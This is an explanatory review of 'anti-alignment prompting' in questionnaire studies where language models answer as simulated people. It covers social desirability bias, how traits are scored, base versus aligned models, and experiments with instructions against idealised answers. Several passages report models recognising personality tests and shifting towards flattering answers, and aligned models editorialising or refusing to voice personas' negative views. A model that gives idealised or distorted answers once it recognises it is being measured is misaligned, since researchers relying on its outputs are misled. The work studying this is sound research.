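# Anti-alignment prompting in simulated questionnaires: what it changes and what it cannot fix

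## Simulated respondents and the instruction against idealised answers

Anti-alignment prompting is a technique for surveys in which a language model answers in place of people. A researcher gives the model a description of a person, a questionnaire and an instruction that discourages idealised answers. Researchers add this instruction because simulated answers tend to describe someone more agreeable, calmer and more virtuous than the people who fill in real questionnaires. "Alignment" refers to the training that comes after a model has first learned to predict text. This training makes the model helpful, polite and harmless, often by using human ratings.

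Simulated answers are cheap and fast, and their uses have spread. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, mention opinion polls, stand-ins for survey participants and the inhabitants of simulated societies. This bias is easiest to see in free comments. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compares real and simulated participants in user-experience research. The simulated participants called what they had looked at easy, clear and reassuring, and their criticisms were mild, along the lines of "maybe too many banners". Real users wrote things like "I gave up". A designer who relied on the simulated comments would not learn that some users never finished. Real users also left optional questions blank unless they had something to add, while the model commented every time.

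### How a questionnaire reaches a model

A simulated respondent is a language model answering a questionnaire as if it were a person. The prompt usually contains a persona (the description of that person), an item (one question or statement) and an answer scale.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) used a fairly typical set-up in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*. They drew 5,441 personas from the makeup of the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, to match the number of human respondents in their data. Each persona listed eight attributes: race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance, interest in politics and how often the person discusses it. This description went into the system prompt, the part of the input that sets the model's role. The user prompt contained one question, its numbered options and an instruction to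 reply with a single number. Each question was asked in a fresh session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

Other researchers build richer personas. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave each of 50 invented people a target level on five personality traits, then turned the levels into adjectives graded with words such as "a bit" or "extremely". In *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2026) had GPT-4 write 310 short biographies, each with a name, an age, an occupation, hobbies and some facts about personality. GPT-4 then rated each person on 1,710 adjectives, using a nine-point scale and explaining every rating. Some studies use no persona and give the model only the questionnaire.

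Researchers call the model many times because its output is partly random, and the same prompt can return a 4 and then a 3. Repeating one persona shows how large that noise is. Most survey simulations need something like a population, which requires running many personas rather than repeating one. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), for instance, each simulated participant responds once and the researchers pool the responses.

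### From an answer to a trait score

Many of these questionnaires measure five broad personality traits known as the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers kindness and trust, and neuroticism covers proneness to worry and low mood. Psychologists meant the traits to be neutral descriptions, but people prefer low neuroticism and high scores on the other four, as Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*.

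A trait score is based on answers to several items. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reproduces ten items for extraversion, including "Am the life of the party", each answered on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). If a simulated respondent answers 4 ("slightly agree") to that item, it contributes 4 points, because agreement indicates more extraversion.

Another of the ten is "Don't talk a lot". Agreeing with this item indicates less extraversion, so it is reverse-keyed, and the researcher has to flip the answer before using it. The flipped score is 6 minus the answer on a five-point scale, or 8 minus the answer on a seven-point scale. On the five-point scale, a respondent who answers 2, "slightly disagree", gets 6 − 2 = 4, the same score that slight agreement earned on the party item. The researcher then averages the scores. A researcher who forgot the flip would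 average 4 and 2, get 3, and record a fairly outgoing respondent as neutral.

(Okada and colleagues use a more elaborate method, item response theory, in which a statistical model estimates a persona's level on a trait from the whole pattern of answers and lets some items count for more than others. The flip is still there, as a plus or minus sign attached to each item.)

Questionnaires include reverse-keyed items because some people agree with almost anything, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. Suppose a respondent answers every item one point too high. Each forward item then adds a point to the score and each reverse-keyed item subtracts one, so the error cancels on a balanced scale. The ten extraversion items are balanced, with five of each kind. The widely used 44-item Big Five Inventory has only 16 reverse-keyed items, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior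 Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes, so the error only partly cancels. With models, reverse-keyed items may have to correct the opposite bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant disagreeing or agreeing with the original question, although the pattern was clear only in English.

Flattering answers do not cancel out in this way. A respondent who wants to seem outgoing will agree with "Am the life of the party" and disagree with "Don't talk a lot", and both answers raise the score once the second item is reverse-scored.

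### The pull towards approved answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others approve of. It is a long-standing problem in surveys of people. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) lists drug use, sexual behaviour and earnings as subjects on which survey answers may mislead. The usual explanation is that respondents want to make a good impression, on an interviewer or on themselves.

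A model has no reputation to protect, so for models "social desirability bias" has to describe a pattern in the answers. Some researchers look for this pattern by comparing a model's answers across prompts. Salecha and colleagues did this and found that scores shifted towards the socially approved ends of the scales once a prompt held enough items to be recognisable as a personality test. Others compare models with people. Chapala and colleagues use "bias" to mean that simulated respondents lean further towards the approved option than human respondents do. The two methods can give different results, because a model whose answers stay the same across prompts may still be much closer to the approved end than the human average.

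Mercer and colleagues found that some of their simulated people accepted both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" as descriptions of themselves. They presented both as good qualities, explaining the first as openness to new ideas and the second as steadfastness. Seven adjectives, including "adulterous", "lewd" and "sadistic", each drew the same answer from all 310 simulated people. Safety training may be the cause, as the researchers suspect, but "flammable" was also among the seven, and few real respondents would describe themselves as sadistic either.

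Alignment training is the most obvious possible cause of idealised answers. Human raters, or models standing in for them, judge candidate answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Li and colleagues observe that this favours prosocial wording, caution about harm and widely acceptable choices, and the options in a questionnaire about values or personality differ in much the same ways. Chapala and colleagues also suspect the training of models not to express harmful stereotypes, which is sensible for a chatbot but a problem when simulating a public that holds some. However, the psychologist Johannes Eichstaedt, a co-author of Salecha's, told Stanford HAI that nobody trains a model to fill in personality tests in a flattering way. Salecha thought the effect was hard to attribute to any one phase of training. The first stage could also contribute, since models learn there from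 human writing, in which people flatter themselves too. Some direct evidence does point to alignment training. Notably, Li and colleagues found a stronger skew after instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) in four of five sizes of one model family. The name "anti-alignment" assumes that alignment training is the cause, but whether the instruction works would not show whether that assumption is correct.

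### The instruction and its relatives

An anti-alignment instruction is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to give idealised, positive or socially approved answers. Here is an example, made up for illustration and taken from no study:

> Answer as this person would on an ordinary day. Do not choose an answer because it sounds good or because others would approve of it. If a less flattering answer fits this person better, give it.

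The instruction leaves the persona, the items and the scale unchanged. Much of its appeal is that it is easy to add and works with any model that accepts a prompt. The alternative is to use a different model. *Synthia* (2025), a method for building personas from social media posts, runs its surveys on models without instruction tuning, because earlier work had found them better at simulating survey responses.

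The instruction steers the model away from the flattering answer but doesn't specify how far to go. The example above doesn't show whether ordinary people score a tenth of a point below the model's usual answer or a point and a half below it.

Several other prompts have a similar purpose and are easy to mistake for an anti-alignment instruction. The mildest is a request for honesty. In one condition, Okada and colleagues told their personas to answer as honestly as possible, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) lists friendly variants that invite the model to share its "honest thoughts" or "genuine perspective". This makes sense with human respondents, who may be hiding the truth, but a simulated respondent has no hidden answer to reveal. If the model's most likely answer for a persona is already idealised, a request for honesty supplies no reason to change it. Okada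 and colleagues compared the honest condition with an instruction to make a really good impression. This measured how far answers can move towards the ideal, whereas an anti-alignment instruction is meant to move them away from it.

The promise not to judge answers also comes from human surveys, where it takes some pressure off people answering sensitive questions. Chapala and colleagues followed this pattern in a preamble telling the model that "your responses will not be evaluated or judged". The promise removes a reason to give flattering answers without telling the model to avoid them. Their preamble also asks for honesty, so any effect it has can't be attributed to either part alone.

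Giving the persona explicit faults is a stronger measure than the instruction, but it also changes who is answering. Li and colleagues rewrote their personas as antisocial, self-interested and tolerant of harm, then ran three models on them. The answers became less benevolent on some measures, such as optimism about fairness. On social desirability, prosociality and harm aversion, they never fell below the human baseline, which is the answers real people from a matching population gave to the same items. If such personas don't bring a model's answers below the human average, one sentence against flattering answers may not do so either. But even if the personas did, that would show little about ordinary respondents, because a person described as selfish is supposed to give selfish answers. The anti-alignment instruction is meant to make answers less idealised when the persona's description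 contains no particular vice.

Faults can also be lost when the biographies are written, before the questionnaire begins. Mercer and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two positive facts and one negative fact about each member of an early population, and it gave negative facts such as "bad time management" or "struggles with work-life balance". If a biography leaves out a more serious fault, an instruction added at the answering stage cannot restore it.

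Another approach is to reword the questionnaire items without changing the simulated respondent. Chapala and colleagues replaced questions about what "you" think with questions about what "this respondent" would think, and removed evaluative words such as "good" and "bad" from some of them. They also reversed some statements, so that a question about how much climate change affects the weather became a question about whether the respondent agrees that the two are unrelated. Li and colleagues tried a related change and found that asking a model to predict a person's choice, rather than to be that person, reduced the skew but did not remove it. A reworded item may measure something slightly different from the original item, which is the one the human respondents answered.

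Some prompts fit none of these descriptions neatly. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) tells its simulated participants "Do not hedge or speak in generalities". This targets vagueness, but a specific answer can still be idealised. Li and colleagues showed models their own first answer, asked whether it reflected the person's background or the model's own preference, and invited them to revise it. The revised answers were less benevolent overall but still more benevolent than the human ones.

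Anti-alignment prompting has no standard name. Chapala and colleagues call their added texts "meta-instructions" and divide them into "priming" and "preamble". Okada and colleagues refer to instruction conditions, and Li and colleagues to prompt-level tools. A reader who searches for one name will miss most of the relevant work, and two studies that use the same name may have tested different sentences, so a prompt's wording is a better guide to what was tested than its name. Many papers also use "alignment" to mean the match between simulated and human answers. Calling that match "closeness to human data" is clumsier but avoids confusing the two meanings.

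### Moved, moved down, moved closer

To say how idealised a set of answers is, one needs a unit. The standardised gap is the simulated mean minus the human mean, divided by the human standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ from one another):

standardised gap = (simulated mean − human mean) / human standard deviation

Salecha and colleagues equate 0.73 points on a five-point extraversion scale with 0.89 human standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.82 points. If people averaged 3.2 and simulated respondents 3.9 (both means are invented for illustration), the gap would be 0.7 / 0.82, or about 0.85 standard deviations. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average simulated respondent would then be more extraverted than roughly 80 per cent of people.

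Lower scores are more flattering for neuroticism, so a gap of −0.85 on that trait is as idealised as a gap of +0.85 on extraversion. Okada and colleagues reverse the sign for neuroticism so that a positive effect always means a shift towards more flattering answers. The gap must be divided by the spread of human answers, because simulated answers often vary less (variance compression) and dividing by their smaller spread would inflate the result. Okada and colleagues' own effect size is a different quantity, which divides the average shift between two instructions by how much that shift varies across personas. If the shift averages 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect size is 2.0, which is large but does not measure how far the simulated answers are from those of real people.

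The gap lets us separate three claims that reports of prompt experiments tend to conflate: that the answers moved, that they moved away from the ideal, and that they moved closer to people's answers. The table keeps the invented means from above (3.2 for people and 3.9 for simulated respondents without an instruction, a gap of +0.85) and shows three results that an instruction might produce.

| Simulated mean with the instruction | Standardised gap | Answers moved | Away from the ideal | Closer to people |
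|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | +1.10 | yes | no | no |
| 3.4 | +0.24 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2.3 | −1.10 | yes | yes | no |

The bottom row shows overcorrection, in which the shift passes the human mean and leaves an error on the other side. A researcher who checked only whether the simulated respondents still looked idealised would think the instruction had worked, even though their answers are now further from human answers than before.

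The table leaves out the case where a model starts below the human mean. Moving that model away from the ideal immediately takes it further from human answers, and only a more flattering answer would bring it closer. This case is not rare. Li and colleagues compared 18 models with human answers in six categories, and 83 of the 108 resulting averages leaned to the benevolent side. A blanket instruction against nice answers also applies to the 25 that did not.

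Chapala and colleagues count a change as a reduction in social desirability bias only if the item initially leaned towards the approved answer, the lean shrank, and the full distribution of answers moved closer to the human one by Jensen-Shannon divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ). When an item that initially leaned away from the approved answer moves closer to the human answers, they record this as better calibration, not reduced bias.

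Comparing a model's answers with and without an instruction can show that they changed, and in which direction, but a human baseline is needed to show that they became closer to human answers. In *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and García-Serna (2026) likewise argue that, in psychological measurement generally, model-generated responses may approximate some human patterns but cannot replace calibration in the target population. The human baseline is itself biased, because people shade their questionnaire answers in their own favour. A simulation that matched it exactly would reproduce that bias.

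## A Big Five test that models recognised

Research on idealised answers from models often starts with an experiment by Salecha and colleagues, who found that a model's personality scores depend on how many questions it receives at once. The models they tested are now old. The newest, Claude 3 and Llama 3, date from early 2024, and the version of GPT-4 that showed the largest effect dates from June 2023. The details of the experiment are still useful because the researchers tried several simple remedies and only one helped.

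### One question or twenty

The questionnaire had 100 Big Five items with a five-point answer scale. Salecha and colleagues gave each model the items one at a time or in batches of up to 20, and started a fresh session for every batch. The instructions were close to those people receive, with an added request for exactly one number per question. They assigned no persona, so the scores describe how each model answers by default.

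Over 30 runs, GPT-4's average scores moved towards the approved end on all five traits:

| Trait | Shift in human standard deviations | Shift in points | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | +1.42 | +0.96 | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Openness | +1.40 | +0.77 | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Agreeableness | +1.20 | +0.77 | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | −1.11 | −0.85 | 2.87 | 2.02 |
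| Extraversion | +0.89 | +0.73 | 3.00 | 3.74 |

The average absolute shift was 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. The researchers also compared eight models on single items and batches of ten. In this comparison, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, GPT-3.5 by 0.48 and Llama 2 by only 0.18. Within each company's range, the larger or newer model shifted more. But Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, shifted less than the older GPT-3.5, so a model's age alone is a poor predictor of how much it shifts.

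Salecha and colleagues think the models' scores shift because the models recognise the test. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for PaLM 2 and 45 per cent for GPT-3.5. But a model that sees several items at once can also adjust each answer to the others, so the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and gave it a single item. Its scores shifted about as much as they did with five items at once. This is fairly good evidence for recognition, since a single item leaves no other answers to adjust to.

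Each of these shifts is a difference between two ways of asking the same model, expressed in human standard deviations, so it doesn't measure how far the model is from people. For agreeableness, the shift of 0.77 points equals 1.20 standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 0.64 points. If people averaged 4.0 (an invented figure), GPT-4's single-item score would be 0.56 standard deviations below the human average and its batch score 0.64 standard deviations above it. A remedy that removed the shift entirely would then leave GPT-4 about as far from people as before. The single-item scores also don't look especially frank, since four of the five lie within about 0.3 points of the middle of the scale, where noncommittal answers would also put them.

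Anyone testing an anti-alignment instruction should keep the number of items per prompt fixed. With GPT-4, switching between sending the whole questionnaire at once and sending each item in a fresh session was enough to move the scores by more than a standard deviation. Two studies that differed in this way could therefore test the same instruction from very different starting scores.

### Reversing every item

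Salecha and colleagues tried to remove the shift. They paraphrased the items by hand, shuffled the whole questionnaire, shuffled only the items within each trait, and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1.2. None of this made much difference, nor did rewording the questionnaire so that every item was positively keyed, which left an average shift of 0.76 points. Only reverse-keying every item helped, cutting GPT-4's average shift from 0.81 points (1.22 standard deviations) to 0.38 (0.54).

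The results don't support splitting the shift evenly between agreement bias and desirability. A constant habit of agreeing would affect the single-item and batch scores equally, so it would cancel out. For agreement bias to contribute to the shift, it would have to grow with the size of the batch. It would then enlarge the shift in extraversion on the all-positive questionnaire and shrink it on the all-reversed one, and the standard questionnaire, which mixes the two kinds of item, would fall somewhere in between. But scores on the standard questionnaire shifted as much as those on the all-positive one.

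The reversed items contained negations, which may explain part of the drop. If a model misreads some negated items, its scores move towards the middle whatever it was inclined to answer. Salecha and colleagues also point out that reverse-keyed items tend to cluster together statistically, so the reversed questionnaire may not measure quite the same thing as the original.

The remaining half is easier to interpret. On the reversed questionnaire, a model can raise its extraversion score only by disagreeing more, so growing agreement cannot produce a shift towards the approved end. A growing preference for "no" could produce one, but it would also lower extraversion on the all-positive questionnaire. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that turning a neutral choice about an English legal text into a yes/no question produced 31 to 203 per cent more negative answers. Here, scores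 moved towards the approved end on both versions, as expected if the items' content mattered and not just the direction of the answer scale.

Reversing the items therefore only partly fixes the trait scores. It reduces the effect of batch size, but Salecha and colleagues did not show that it brings the answers closer to human data. Chapala and colleagues, who reversed political items, did have voters' answers for comparison. Reversal also makes trait scores harder to compare with the available human norms, which come from people who answered the standard wording.

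### Recognition in newer models

Newer models are at least as good at recognising these tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four well-known questionnaires. Each model received an item and a list of the traits or values the questionnaire covers, and had to say which one the item measures. The average score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing among the Big Five would score 0.2. When the most informative word of an item was blanked out, GPT-5 supplied it 79 per cent of the time.

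Disguising the items might work better than the paraphrases that Salecha and colleagues tried, which stayed close to the original meaning. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, rewrote all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory to make the trait less obvious. "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. Eight open models then identified the traits less reliably, and their recognition score fell from 0.85 to 0.68. The models' answers to items on the same trait also became less alike. The trait an item measured explained 49 per cent of the variation in item scores before the rewrite and 24 per cent after it.

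This supports the idea that models respond to the obvious purpose of an item. But less consistent answers are not necessarily less flattering, and the rewritten items would need new human norms. Neither study repeats the batch experiment, so neither shows how large the shift would be in current models.

Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, offer some evidence that models' scores are becoming more idealised. They collected published Big Five results for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025 and combined the five traits into a desirability score from 0 to 1, which rose by about 0.047 a year. They count extraversion as undesirable, although people generally prefer more of it. This matters little because extraversion hardly changed over the period, and counting it as desirable would still leave a rise of about 0.042 a year. A bigger problem is that the scores come from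 several different tests, so part of the trend could reflect the tests if researchers gave newer models different ones from older models.

### Is alignment training the cause?

Salecha and colleagues did not test what caused the shift. The most direct way to find out what alignment training does is to compare a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, with its aligned version.

Two such comparisons used ordinary questionnaires. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave the Big Five Inventory to six small base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, with no significant change in extraversion or conscientiousness. On every trait except agreeableness, the tuned models' scores also varied less across repeated runs and prompts. (The paper gives the difference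 in openness as about 1.5 standard deviations. But that figure is a coefficient from a logistic regression, which shows how well openness separates tuned models from base models and not how far apart their averages are.)

Song and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after tuning, including newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Agreeableness scores rose in all four pairs, by an average of 0.56 points on a five-point scale. They also measured how likely each model was to produce various replies to everyday requests for advice. Tuning had no consistent effect on the replies linked to agreeableness and two other prosocial values, which became more likely in seven comparisons and less likely in five.

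Alignment training does not always push models towards what people approve of, either. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRAIT, a benchmark that replaces statements such as "I'm outgoing and sociable" with 8,000 short scenarios. In one, a person who walks to clear their head finds that inviting friends spoils the peace, and asks what to do. The model chooses among four options, two typical of someone high on the trait being tested and two typical of someone low on it. Scores run from 0 to 100.

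Lee and colleagues followed one model, Llama 2 7B, through two stages of alignment training. Instruction tuning raised agreeableness by 22.9 points and conscientiousness by 10.4, and lowered neuroticism by 16.5, all shifts towards socially approved answers. But it also lowered extraversion by 22.9 points and openness by 8.2, and people generally prefer high scores on both. The resulting profile looks more like a careful assistant than an ideal person. An instruction against socially approved answers would not restore the lost extraversion, and might lower it further.

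The next stage, preference tuning, uses ratings of candidate answers, and it changed no trait by more than 2.7 points. This is a little surprising, since learning from ratings sounds more like learning to please than the rest of alignment training does. The training data may explain the small effect. The researchers classified the examples and found that the instruction data leaned towards one end of most traits, and scores moved in the same direction as that data for seven of the eight traits in the benchmark. The preference data was close to balanced. A different set of ratings might have had a larger effect, so the result from this one model doesn't show that preference tuning has little effect in general.

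Together, these comparisons are good evidence that alignment training contributes to idealised answers, and the effect of instruction tuning is the best documented. They don't show that alignment training causes the whole shift that Salecha and colleagues found, because none of them varied the number of items per prompt in base models. They also don't show whether the base models' answers were any closer to people's.

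### Base models have errors of their own

Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) addressed that last question in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, using base and aligned versions of six open models. They built personas to match 1,322 participants in an earlier US survey, then asked each model for four words describing Democratic Party supporters and four describing Republican Party supporters. They dropped one pair of models, which mostly returned a single word, and compared the remaining five pairs with the human answers.

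The aligned models chose more positive, less negative and less extreme words than the base models. The base models were too negative compared with people, and alignment training overcorrected. It also moved the answers further from people's in extremity. Training did improve some other measures. For example, base models mentioned social groups too often, and aligned models came closer to the human rate. People and base models both described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, and the difference was much smaller in aligned models. A smaller difference may be desirable in a chatbot, but it makes a simulation of US voters less accurate.

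This task differs greatly from a Big Five questionnaire because the questions are about other people, not the respondent. It still shows why undoing alignment training would be the wrong goal. An instruction that fully cancelled the training's effect on tone would bring back the base model's answers, including their errors.

The newest comparison, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), also concerns judgements of others. The researchers showed eleven base and instruction-tuned models the same short descriptions of people that roughly 500 human participants per task had rated. Social scientists use such descriptions because varying many details at once hides the purpose of the study, which makes people less guarded. In one task, German participants said how close a relationship they could imagine with the person described, and they kept more distance from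 people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models reversed this and rated people from Syria more favourably than people from Poland or Ukraine. Across the four tasks, the socially desirable pattern was strongest in instruction-tuned models. Weeber and colleagues hypothesise that an explicit mention of a marginalised group triggers behaviour learned in alignment training, which would be another case of a model responding to a recognisable cue.

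Some researchers conclude that simulations should use base models from the start. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that many reported failures come from telling an assistant to play a person, whereas a base model has already learned from the writing of millions of people. Kang has base models write long first-person life stories and then answer surveys as the people in them. On Pew Research Center opinion polls, the resulting answers were closer to human answers than those from earlier persona methods. Lyman and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because most of their base models kept writing after the four words, and the researchers needed another model to extract the answers.

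### What a prompt can still change

An anti-alignment instruction doesn't change the trained model, but it can still be useful because prompts can change a model's answers a great deal. Its limits are clearest where researchers have directly asked aligned models for unflattering material.

In another experiment, Lyman and colleagues gave models a persona and an attitude, such as a member of one religion who dislikes members of another, and asked for that person's opinion. When the aligned models received the same prompt as the base models, about two-thirds of their replies contained remarks from the standpoint of an AI assistant. After the researchers added an instruction to answer "without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant", that share fell to just under a quarter, but refusals became more common. A third of the personas disliked the other group, and about a third of the base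 models' replies said something negative about it. Even with the added instruction, only about 9 per cent of the aligned models' replies did.

Refusals can bias a survey's results. If a model refuses mainly when the persona would say something unpleasant, the remaining answers will make the simulated population look nicer than it should, so researchers need to report refusals alongside the average score. The risk depends on the task. Refusals almost disappeared when Lyman and colleagues asked for four words about party supporters.

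Lee and colleagues tried to shift the personality scores of four aligned models with prompts that told them to be high or low on a trait and explained what the trait means. On a scale where 100 means that every answer fitted the prompt, the average was 85.2. The prompts worked least well when the requested trait was unflattering. High neuroticism reached only 72.3 and high psychopathy 79.8, and low conscientiousness was also hard to obtain. The abstract's phrase "limited effectiveness" is fair, though these scores are well above the 50 that random choices would give. GPT-4 averaged 95.2 over all traits, so part of the difficulty may have come from weaker models. An anti-alignment instruction has to move answers in the direction where these prompts worked least well, and it doesn't name a trait.

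A more recent result suggests that ability is no longer the main obstacle. Han, Song and colleagues gave models a questionnaire item and a target score and asked for the response that would produce it. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.47, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7. A capable model can therefore give a less flattering answer when the prompt specifies one. The instruction "Do not give idealised answers" specifies no score, and the right correction probably differs between traits, since alignment training moves some up and others down. A researcher could put the human averages into the prompt, but would first have to collect them from people.

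## Direct instructions against positive answers in personality simulations

Researchers seldom run the same personality simulation with and without an instruction against positive answers. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* and found that the instruction only partly corrected the skew toward flattering answers. Mercer and colleagues used no such instruction, but they published their prompts, which makes their study useful for seeing what ordinary role-play produces.

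### A personality study repeated with simulated people

Mercer and colleagues repeated the study behind HEXACO, a model of personality with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Honesty-humility has no direct counterpart in the Big Five, and people who score low on it are more willing to deceive and exploit others. In the original 2004 study, Ashton, Lee and Goldberg had 310 people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, then looked for adjectives that went together. The replication appeared in October 2026 and used GPT-4, an old model by then, to play 310 invented people.

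GPT-4 wrote the biographies for a list of occupations that roughly followed the 2021 census of England and Wales, giving each person two virtues and one fault. Lee Scott, an 18-year-old personal trainer, is motivated and disciplined but "can be overly competitive", a mild and socially acceptable fault. Maggie Dupont, a pet carer, is patient and kind but sometimes manipulates people into doing what she wants. Although some faults are as serious as Maggie's, having two virtues for every fault probably makes the population look good before the survey starts.

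Mercer and colleagues' survey prompt began, "You are a character in a simulation. Answer the next question in character." The biography, an adjective and the rating scale followed. The prompt doesn't mention honesty, faults or social approval. The simulated people found something good to say about both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" without any instruction for or against flattering answers.

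To find the traits, the researchers used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions. When they extracted six dimensions, three resembled human traits. They called these dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness because most of the adjectives described the low end of the trait. None of the six corresponded to conscientiousness or emotionality. The researchers preferred a solution with ten dimensions, eight of which resembled HEXACO traits. In this solution, emotionality split into three dimensions, one about masculinity and femininity, one about sentimentality and one about anxiety. The remaining two of the ten, "unheroic" and "unartistic", had no clear human equivalent.

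The researchers preferred ten dimensions to six partly because of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the items on a scale correlate with one another. Three of the six dimensions had an alpha above 0.9, but the other three had negative values, which normally means something is wrong with the scale. The cause may be the scoring, because alpha only makes sense if all the items are scored in the same direction. The three dimensions with high values consist mostly of adjectives with similar meanings, while the other three mix opposites, such as "mild" and "unbold" with "fierce" and "bullish". If the researchers didn't reverse the scores for one set before calculating alpha, the two sets would cancel out, and the six dimensions could be more coherent than they concluded.

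A coherent structure does not show how flattering the answers are. Principal component analysis depends on how ratings vary together, which would not change if every simulated person became half a point kinder. The researchers also standardised the ratings, as the 2004 study had done, to remove differences in how respondents use the scale. So 310 unusually nice people could reproduce all six traits perfectly. The human sample is also not a close match for judging average levels, because it had 200 women and 110 men, whereas GPT-4 wrote 200 biographies of men and 102 of women, with the rest unclear.

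### The same people played by other models

Mercer and colleagues next gave the 310 simulated people a standard 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. They ran it on GPT-4 and three other models, then correlated the scores with GPT-4's earlier adjective ratings. The table omits the signs of the correlations because most of the adjective dimensions measure the low end of a trait.

| Trait | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Phi-4 | Llama 3.2 |
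|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Emotionality | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Openness | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Three of the models put the simulated people in much the same order. Phi-4 did about as well as GPT-4 itself, perhaps because its makers trained it on GPT-4's output, as the researchers point out. The version of Llama 3.2 they used is much smaller, at 3 billion parameters, and its scores correlated only weakly with GPT-4's ratings. An instruction against positive answers might well lower that model's average agreeableness, but it couldn't make Maggie score as more manipulative than her neighbours if the model hardly uses her biography.

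Like the trait structure, these correlations don't depend on the average. Two models could rank people identically on honesty even if one scored everyone a point higher.

One comparison in the study bears on flattering answers, although the researchers changed the biographies, not the instruction. In an earlier population, GPT-4 had given people mild faults and mostly professional jobs, including 20 architects and 20 entrepreneurs. Everyone in that population gave the same answer to 44 adjectives, compared with seven in the final population. The 44 included "dishonest", "deceitful" and "untruthful", and no honesty-humility dimension emerged from that population. After the researchers obtained a wider range of faults, dishonesty became the first dimension in several solutions. They think the faults made the difference, which is plausible, but the mix of jobs changed too.

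An instruction against positive answers may not be able to make simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. If they all reject "dishonest" equally firmly, an instruction that makes each of them a little less firm would bring their average closer to the human one, but they would still all be equally honest. In real populations, some people are much less honest than others, and reproducing this requires some basis for choosing which simulated people should be less honest.

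### A test with and without the instruction

*Agentic Society* (2024) had already found the skew that Bai and colleagues tried to correct when it compared a population played by the Chinese model GLM-4 with real survey data. The simulated people scored much higher than the general population on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and much lower on neuroticism. The paper suggests that a model can behave in an idealised way without representing everyone else as ideal. If that is right, the model may have a more realistic picture of people than its answers suggest, and a prompt might be enough to make it answer accordingly.

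Bai and colleagues drew basic facts about each simulated person, such as age, gender and occupation, from census statistics, then had a language model add life experiences, interests and habits. The model took a Big Five test as each person. The researchers plotted the average score on each trait against age and compared the curves with those from human surveys. They chose age because personality changes over a lifetime in similar ways in many countries.

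In one experiment, an "antialignment" prompt lowered agreeableness and conscientiousness and slightly raised neuroticism. All three changes go against the usual skew, but they only partly corrected it. This is the most direct evidence that such an instruction can make simulated personalities more realistic, and it is encouraging that the scores did not overshoot the human values. However, it is just one experiment, and the small change in neuroticism suggests that the instruction works better on some traits than on others.

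I would not read the fall in agreeableness as proof that the model had been holding back a realistic picture.

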